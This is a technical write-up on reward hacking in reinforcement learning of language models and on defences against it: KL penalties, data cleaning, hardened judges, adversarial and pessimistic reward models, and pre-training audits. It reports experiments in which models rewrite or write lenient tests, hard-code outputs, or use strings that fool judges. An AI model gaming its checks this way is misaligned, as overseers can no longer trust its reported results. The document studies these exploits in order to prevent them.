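Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference policy with the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of the people it imitates, and a parameter α sets how implausible a model must be to be dropped. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it.

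Suppose one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks a person what to do.

If α is small enough, the true model of the people stays in the set with high probability. The imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the people do, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the people. If the people never take an action, no policy within a finite KL limit can take it.

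Requests for help become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but it is less clear how soon. The 2021 paper bounds the gap between the people's probabilities and the lowest ones in the set. This bound contains the factor 1/α³, where α must be smaller than the true model's starting weight. If that model takes 100 bits to describe, the factor exceeds 10^90, so the bound offers no practical reassurance.

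Nobody could run this imitator exactly, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They suggest an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble could leave out a plausible model. They also expect any constraint of this kind to limit superhuman performance, since it rules out actions that people would never take.

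### Exploits in the training data

The reference policy also learns exploits that its training data contain. Suppose an exploit has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under a clean reference policy. A developer then fine-tunes that policy on 10,000 examples, 100 of which show the exploit. If the fine-tuned policy copies that frequency, the probability rises to 1 in 100. Always using the exploit then requires a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference instead of 11.5.

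| | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| KL cost of always using the exploit | 11.5 nats | 4.6 nats |
| Highest frequency under a 5-nat cap | 49% | 100% |
| Frequency at β = 0.15, with a one-point advantage | 0.8% | 89% |
| Draws for best-of-n to include it half the time | 69,000 | 69 |

The developer could easily miss the change. If honest examples have a quality of 1 and exploits 0, the 100 exploits lower the average quality of the data by only 0.01.

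*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how such examples get in. Its task asks a model to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, so it can earn the reward by rewriting the test. The researchers collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, which got through because the filter relied on the same test that o4-mini had learned to bypass. Moya and colleagues prove a related limit for reinforcement learning. If the verifier's verdicts are the only information about correctness in a training record, the record looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, so no monitor can find the errors from that record alone.

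Khalifa and colleagues then trained eight open models by GRPO. Without the fine-tuning, only two learned to cheat. After fine-tuning on the filtered solutions, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80 to 90% of responses at their peak, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero despite being fine-tuned on the same data. When they removed the cheats from the data before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the share of correct solutions reached about 78%, the highest in the comparison.

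If fine-tuning gave cheating a probability of 1.2%, reaching 96% requires a KL divergence of at least 4.1 nats, compared with 10.9 nats from a starting probability of 1 in 100,000. Khalifa and colleagues report neither the KL divergence nor a penalty coefficient, so the runs don't test a KL limit. The contamination may have mattered mostly by making the exploit more likely to be sampled. If each training step drew eight responses to each of 32 problems, the first 100 steps produced 25,600 responses. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 100 would appear about 256 times, while one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would have only a 23% chance of appearing at all.

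Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. With 5% cheats, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% cheating and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With 10% or 20%, both reached roughly 45 to 52%. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% with any of the three shares, but took longer with 5%. They conclude that the share of cheats matters, rather than their number, and contrast this with earlier work on deliberate data poisoning, in which a fixed number of bad samples was enough at any dataset size. Their experiment can't separate the effect of share from that of number, because in a set of fixed size, 5, 10 and 20% are also 100, 200 and 400 examples.

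Honest examples in the fine-tuning data also matter. Qwen2.5-3B cheated in about 60% of responses after reinforcement learning without fine-tuning, more than it did with fine-tuning on data containing 5% cheats. The fine-tuning data can also determine which exploit a policy uses. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini sometimes had, whereas Qwen2.5-3B without fine-tuning changed the target number to one it could reach.

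Training on text that only describes exploits may also change their probability. In preliminary experiments at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking by Claude without showing examples of it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). Reward hacking rose or fell depending on the documents.

### How long a rare exploit takes to spread

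Prime Intellect, a company that sells reinforcement learning tools, measured the effect of an exploit's starting frequency more directly in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Llama-3.2-1B wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for including a particular word. The table shows how long each word took to appear in half the stories. The last column comes from the KL cost formula.

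| Word | Frequency before training | Steps to reach 50% | Least KL to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 2.5 nats |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 2.2 nats |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 2.0 nats |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 1.4 nats |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.6 nats |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 nats |

Rarer words took longer to reach 50%, but by step 100 every word had either reached it or was close. The frequencies match whole numbers of stories out of 640 (1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535). If 640 was the sample size, the frequencies of the three rarest words are based on one to three stories each.

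Prime Intellect concludes that rarity only slows an exploit's spread and never makes it safe. The experiment is too short to show this for very rare exploits. With 128 responses per step, "Tuesday" would turn up about once every five steps at first, but a one-in-a-million word would turn up about once in 7,800 steps, which is far longer than the run.

Starting frequency is only one influence on how quickly an exploit spreads. In other runs, Prime Intellect planted a hidden reward for the word "silver" in a writing task with explicit rules. Half the responses earned the hidden reward after 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every rule to earn the visible reward, which it almost never managed. This took 77 steps when the model earned partial credit and could improve gradually.

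Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found the same on a larger scale. They did 325 training runs on programming problems with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, a model could earn full reward by writing its own lenient test function. They recorded the step at which at least half the responses were exploits. A policy with a higher initial exploit rate sometimes took substantially longer to reach that step. Either drawing more responses per prompt or starting with the easiest problems made it come sooner. A simulator fitted to ten small runs helped them choose four problem orderings that delayed it by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings.

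In a variant where a program only had to pass the examples in the prompt, Deng and colleagues found that many early responses were faulty programs that happened to pass, and few hard-coded the expected outputs, but hard-coding later came to dominate. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty doesn't predict this, because it would preserve the reference policy's ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded responses to each prompt. One possible reason for the shift is that hard-coding works on almost any problem, so learning to do it on one helps on the others.

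None of these runs shows what a strict KL limit would have done. Deng and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 in most runs, and passing the tests earned three points, enough to offset 3,000 nats of KL divergence before any rescaling of the rewards. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) varied the strength of the penalty in a related experiment. With no penalty, a policy that could write its own test function exploited that ability in 49.8% of responses. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the exploit, but accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's, so the policy lost most of what it would have gained from training.

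## Measures that correct the reward instead of the distance

Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, an exploit comes to dominate the policy's outputs once its advantage in proxy reward exceeds about β · ln(1/p), where p is its probability under the reference policy. A stronger penalty raises that threshold for both exploits and honest improvements. Developers can instead reduce the exploit's advantage by retraining the judge or reward model that overrates it. If the retraining is accurate, honest improvements keep their full reward.

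### Retraining a judge on answers with no content

After their policy collapsed into bare openers, Zhao and colleagues built a more resistant judge, Master-RM. They started with an existing set of 160,000 graded examples, each containing a question, the correct answer, a model's response and a yes-or-no verdict. They picked 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it wrong. One of these sentences is only a statement that the problem requires finding the mode, median and average of some donations. The new examples contain none of the ten strings from their test. They then fine-tuned judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples.

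| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest single rate | Agreement with humans (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM, 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM, 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, and the truncated answers mainly reduced the worst cases. The verdicts in the original examples came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts the ten strings 67% of the time. The models trained on its verdicts showed little of this weakness, probably because it was grading full responses, which it usually grades correctly.

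The truncated answers helped much less against unfamiliar strings. Li, Wu and Liu tested both fine-tuned 7B judges on the strings from their automated search, and counted a judge as fooled on a question if any string worked. Master-RM was fooled on between 2% and 10% of questions on each of the four benchmarks. The rates for the judge trained without the truncated answers were at most 1.2 percentage points higher.

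Even an imperfect judge can remove the incentive to collapse. A string that the judge accepts 3% of the time gets less reward on average than honest answers from a policy that is right 10% of the time, so the policy gains nothing by switching to it at any β. The incentive remains on questions that the policy almost never gets right.

For mathematics, Zhao and colleagues also recommend leaving the question out of the judge's prompt, which cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate to 3% on MATH and to zero on AIME and GSM8K. Many general questions can't be graded this way, because the reference answer makes sense only alongside the question. Reasoning and majority voting had mixed effects on the larger judge and raised Qwen2.5-7B's average false-positive rate from 13% to 40%.

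### Hardening a judge with strings from a search

Li, Wu and Liu turned the strings from their search into training data. They assembled 10,000 examples for each judge and used them to train a small adapter on top of it. Half were correct answers in untidy formats, which the judge had to accept. The other half, which it had to reject, mixed bare strings, ordinary wrong answers and strings placed inside plausible solutions.

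To measure protection against unfamiliar attacks, they trained each judge only on strings found with models of its own family, such as Llama, and tested it on different strings found with other families. They compared sampling the training strings from the pool as it was with sorting the pool into nine kinds by surface features, such as the type of conversation markup, and giving each kind equal weight. The table gives false-positive rates on the unfamiliar strings.

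| Judge | Before | Sampling from the pool | Equal weight for nine kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 30.4% | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Sampling from the pool failed for Omni-Judge because one kind of conversation markup made up 44% of the Llama strings. On the general dataset, nearly all the remaining errors came from strings that imitate a "Reference Answer" heading. The search had found these strings only with Qwen models.

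More training strings did not always help. With five strings, Omni-Judge's acceptance rate for unfamiliar attacks fell to 1.3%, but it also rejected 16.5% of correct answers. With ten strings covering all nine kinds, the rate was 4.0% and it accepted every correct answer. With fifty strings, mostly of two kinds, the rate rose to 99.9%, far worse than with no defence. That judge accepted only 0.7% of attacks that used strings from its training family, so it would have looked safe to a developer who tested only on those. The number of strings made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR. Each result comes from a single training run.

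A second search with a different random seed found 3,954 new strings. With these, Qwen3-30B's rate rose from 0.4% to 10.3%, and Omni-Judge's was 12.3% with the better recipe. Some of Qwen3-30B's rise may reflect the size of the new pool, since a judge counts as fooled if any one string works.

The small-policy experiments described earlier used the hardened Qwen3-30B, trained by sampling from the pool, as the retrained judge. None of the ten runs on either dataset collapsed with this judge.

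| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers per MATH run (of 8,000 responses) | 655 | 42 |
| Share of accepted MATH answers that were right | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| True accuracy during training, MATH | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| True accuracy during training, GSM8K | 6.2% | 12.8% |

Accepted empty responses fell from 11,594 to 74 over the twenty runs, although the search had not targeted the empty response. This is good evidence that a judge can learn to reject a class of exploits from related examples. But some runs still ended in very short answers, so a better judge does not eliminate every kind of instability.

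Cleaning the response before the judge reads it can protect some judges without retraining. A program can strip out the conversation markup that fools Omni-Judge, but the same kind of cleaning left Qwen3-30B's false-positive rate at 97%.

### Adversarial training of reward models

A developer can check a judge's verdict on a maths problem against the known answer, but no such check exists for a reward model that scores helpfulness or style. Bukharin and colleagues use disagreement between two reward models as a sign that one of them is wrong. Their procedure has five steps:

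1. Take the reward model under attack and a second one, and rescale both so that their scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Train an attacking policy by reinforcement learning. If the first model scores a response above the reference policy's average for that prompt, the reward is that score minus about ten times the second model's score. Otherwise the policy receives a much lower reward.
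3. Keep only the responses that the first model still scores above average and on which the two models disagree far more than they do on the reference policy's responses.
4. Pair each of these with an ordinary response that the first model scores above average, and record the ordinary response as preferred.
5. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again.

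The attacking policy's reward is the first model's score minus ten times the second's. If the first model gives a response 2 points and the second gives it −1, the policy earns 2 + 10 = 12. If both models give it 2 points, the policy earns 2 − 20 = −18. The heavy weight on the second model matters because two models can disagree about how good a response is while both rate it highly. In a test with a simulated true reward, the attack produced clearly overrated responses on 93% of training prompts, compared with 16% when the weights were equal.

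Human annotators agreed that the attack had found bad responses in 100% of cases for one leading public reward model, 83% for another and 79% for a third. The first model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, and the third gave high scores to responses without punctuation.

After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that developers could train longer without losing quality. The procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the pairs resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them. A method that needs less compute,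 which labels responses to other prompts as bad, also performed well but was less stable.

The attacking policy had no KL penalty, so many of its responses may be out of reach for a policy that does. Retraining on them still reduced an ordinary exploit in the simulated setting, where the policy padded its answers very little. Running the same attack under a KL limit would concentrate the new pairs on exploits that a penalised policy could reach.

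### When several models share an error

A developer can also train with several reward models, using either the average of their scores or that average minus a multiple of the scores' standard deviation. According to Bukharin and colleagues, earlier experiments, including those of Coste and colleagues, show that such ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it.

Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to make the same mistakes, so combining them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, five models that each had a 30% chance of overrating a response would all overrate it only 0.24% of the time. But if half the variance of each model's error is common to all of them, the average of five models still has 60% of a single model's error variance, and the average of a thousand models still has 50%.

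Subtracting the standard deviation can even favour an exploit that all the models overrate over a good answer. Suppose five models give an exploit an average score of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an unusual but good answer the same average with a standard deviation of 1. After the subtraction, the exploit scores 2.8 and the good answer 2.

Rater biases are the most likely source of shared errors. Zhang and colleagues needed only about 100 biased pairs to teach a reward model to prefer lists, and every model trained on those comparisons would see the same pairs, whatever its random seed. Adversarial training doesn't find such errors either, because its reward steers the attacking policy away from any response that both models overrate, as the −18 in the example shows. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses these errors.

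Attacks on one of the Nemotron reward models did not work on the other, which is weak evidence that errors differ between models. It is weak because the attack on the larger model rewarded responses that the smaller one scored very low.

Reward models trained on different raters, or a judge that uses different information, would share fewer errors. When an ensemble disagrees about an exploit, subtracting the disagreement from the reward can make the exploit much harder to reach. At β = 0.1, an exploit with a two-point reward advantage becomes common if its reference probability is above about 1 in 485 million. If the subtraction cuts the advantage to half a point, the threshold rises to about 1 in 150.

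### A reward model that scores low when unsure

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, try to make a single reward model cautious. They begin with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it as follows:

1. For each prompt, draw 64 responses from the fine-tuned language model and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Lower that response's score relative to the score of an ordinary response.
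3. In the same update, keep the reward model's predictions close to the recorded human preferences.

The third step stops the reward model from lowering every response's score. A response keeps a high score if the preference data require it and loses it otherwise.

They tested the method on summarising Reddit posts, with policies and reward models of 1 billion parameters. They measured quality by how often another language model preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one. Before reinforcement learning, the policy won 25.6% of these comparisons.

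| Reward model | KL penalty | Wins against human summaries | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | On | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | Off | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | On | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | Off | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The last row shows that a large divergence does not by itself make a policy worse. A policy 114 nats from the reference wrote summaries as good as those of a policy 9 nats away, because the reward model no longer gave bad summaries high scores. Adding the KL penalty lowered this policy's performance by almost five percentage points.

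The results don't show that the pessimistic reward model is better than a penalty. Its best policy scored 40.8%, and the ordinary reward model with a penalty scored 40.2%, a gap too small to mean much without repeated runs. The difference was clearer on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the pessimistic method reached 98.3% and the ordinary method with a penalty 91.8%. On that task, the same language model produced the preference labels and the final score.

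It is also unclear why the reward model stayed accurate at 114 nats. Its training used only the best of 64 draws, which is about 3.2 nats from the model that produced them. The accompanying theorem covers best-of-n policies whose behaviour the preference data represent, not policies trained by PPO. Much of the 114 nats may come from harmless changes of wording. Such a reward model also keeps any bias that the preference data support, because the third step preserves it.

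### Flat rewards, selective penalties and bounds

Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often happens at sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. Nearly identical responses should have nearly the same true quality, so a large gap in their scores must be an error. *Gradient regularisation* steers training away from such peaks by subtracting a multiple of the squared size of the gradient (the direction and steepness of improvement) from the objective. To estimate this term with little computation, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two.

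In their experiments, gradient regularisation worked better than a KL penalty, both with learned reward models and with AI judges. In one run with a judge, the gradient grew sharply just as the true reward collapsed, and regularisation prevented both. They also find that periodically resetting the reference policy leads training to flatter regions, which may explain why resets improved true reward earlier. The theory assumes that responses vary continuously, but text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues point out that it also doesn't rule out regions where the reward is flat but wrong. A general preference for bold type could create such a region, since many slightly different bold answers would all score too highly.

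*GARDO*, which trains image generators, keeps the KL penalty but applies it to only about 10% of the samples in each batch. It ranks every image in the batch by the proxy reward and by two other reward models, and penalises the images that rank much higher by the proxy than by the other two. If an image ranks above 95% of the batch by the proxy and above 30% and 40% by the others, its uncertainty score is 0.95 minus the average of the other two ranks, 0.35, which gives 0.6. The remaining images can move away from the reference without penalty. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, this one depends on which rewards are suspect.

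The method reduced hacking of several image rewards without slowing training, but its experiments do not cover language models. It depends on disagreement, so it would not penalise a shared error. It also periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, so an exploit that has already become more common can then be reached within a smaller KL divergence.

Bounding the reward limits how much KL divergence an exploit can offset. At β = 0.1, the reward for the gibberish that beat GPT-5's answers could offset the penalty on 263 nats. If a developer caps scores at two points above the reference policy's average, no exploit can offset the penalty on more than about 20 nats. The cap also removes the heavy tails that make a KL penalty useless in theory. However, an excellent answer and an exploit that both exceed the cap earn the same reward, so the optimal policy produces them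 in the same ratio as the reference policy does.

Bounding the reward does not help if β is too small, as in the collapsed run of Zhao and colleagues, where the judge gave only 0 or 1. Rescaling rewards within groups can also widen their range. If a judge accepts one of 16 responses, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation increases the gap between accepted and rejected responses from 1 to about 4.1.

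Replacing KL with another divergence changes the penalty for producing a rare string, but the penalty still depends on how often the reference policy produces that string.

### An audit before training

A developer can look for exploits before any reinforcement learning, using only the reference policy and the proxy reward:

1. Choose a prompt and draw a large number of responses from the reference policy.
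2. Rank them by proxy reward.
3. Read the highest-scoring ones and mark any that are bad.

The number of responses determines how rare an exploit the audit can find. If a behaviour has probability p under the reference policy, the chance that it never appears in 20,000 responses is (1 − p)^20,000. This is 5% when p is about 1.5 in 10,000, so any more common behaviour has at least a 95% chance of appearing. A policy that always uses an exploit at that threshold has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/0.00015), or 8.8 nats, from the reference policy, so the audit covers exploits that a policy can always use within about 8.8 nats.

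| Responses per prompt | Rarest exploit found with 95% probability | KL cost of always using it | KL cost of using it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 12.7 | 5.7 |

The last column matters because a policy doesn't need to use an exploit every time. After an audit with 20,000 responses, a policy could still use a slightly rarer exploit in half its responses with a KL divergence of less than 4 nats. Under a cap of 5 nats on that prompt, it could use the exploit in up to about 64% of them.

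Ranking limits how many responses need to be read. If one honest response in 1,000 outscores the exploit, about 20 honest responses will rank above it, and reading the top 50 will find it. Ranking doesn't work for a judge that answers only yes or no, because all accepted responses tie. If the judge accepts 5,000 responses and three of them are exploits, reading 100 accepted responses at random has only a 6% chance of finding one. Sorting the accepted responses from shortest to longest would put empty answers and bare openers at the top.

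Common habits need a different check. A bulleted list may add only half a point, so the highest-scoring responses won't look unusual. The developer can compare how often lists appear in the whole sample and in the top 1%. If the share of responses with lists rises from 10% to 40%, the reward favours lists, and the reader can then judge whether the lists improve the answers.

The audit misses several kinds of exploit:

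- It misses exploits rarer than the threshold, including the one-word answer "Solution" in the earlier example, which had a probability of 1 in 2,000,000. A loose KL limit permits these if training can reach them in stages.
- It misses exploits on prompts outside the audit. If a developer spreads 20,000 responses over 200 prompts, a 1.5-in-10,000 exploit that works on only one of them has a 1.5% chance of appearing.
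- It misses errors that the reader shares with the reward model. A fluent but wrong answer, or a long and confident one, can pass a check by hand.
- It becomes out of date whenever the reference policy or the reward changes.

When the audit finds an exploit, the developer can add examples of it to the reward model's training data, as Zhao and colleagues did with truncated answers. The examples should vary, because correcting single outputs may leave the reward model scoring similar ones too high. If the exploit came from the fine-tuning data, removing it from that data makes the reference policy produce it less often.

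An audit also helps a developer choose β. Suppose the proxy reward is bounded so that no exploit can beat an ordinary answer by more than one point, and an audit of 20,000 responses to a prompt has found no exploits. Any exploit it missed on that prompt probably has a reference probability below 1.5 in 10,000. A β of 0.12 is then enough to keep such an exploit below half of the trained policy's responses, and a β of 0.24 keeps it below 1%. The same β also limits genuine improvements that are equally rare.

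### What the KL penalty is still good for

The KL penalty is still the easiest protection to add for an ordinary reward model. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, removing it reduced the policy's win rate from 40.2% to 7.2%. The penalty keeps the policy from drifting into gibberish or repetitive filler, which are very unlikely under the reference, and it helps preserve general abilities and keep training stable. It provides these benefits even when no one knows where the reward model is wrong.

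An audit also complements a KL penalty. The audit finds the exploits that the reference policy produces fairly often, and the penalty can outweigh the reward from rarer ones. Neither would be enough alone, because a penalty strict enough to stop common exploits would also stop most learning, and no practical audit can find strings that the reference policy produces once in a billion samples.

The divergence is a useful warning sign even if the developer doesn't penalise it. In Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, it surged as response length fell. An average over all prompts can hide such a change. If a policy adopts a 15-nat exploit on one prompt in 100, the average rises by only 0.15 nats, but the largest per-prompt value shows the exploit clearly.

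A developer can also use the log-ratio of each response to choose which responses to read. Sorting by both the total and the per-token log-ratio brings up long, unusual responses as well as short exploits, which may stand out only in the per-token ranking.

The alarm gives both false warnings and false reassurance. The successful policy trained on the pessimistic reward would have triggered it at 114 nats, while a policy that adopts bold type can stay below one nat. A high value is a reason to read the responses, but they still need to be read when the value is low.
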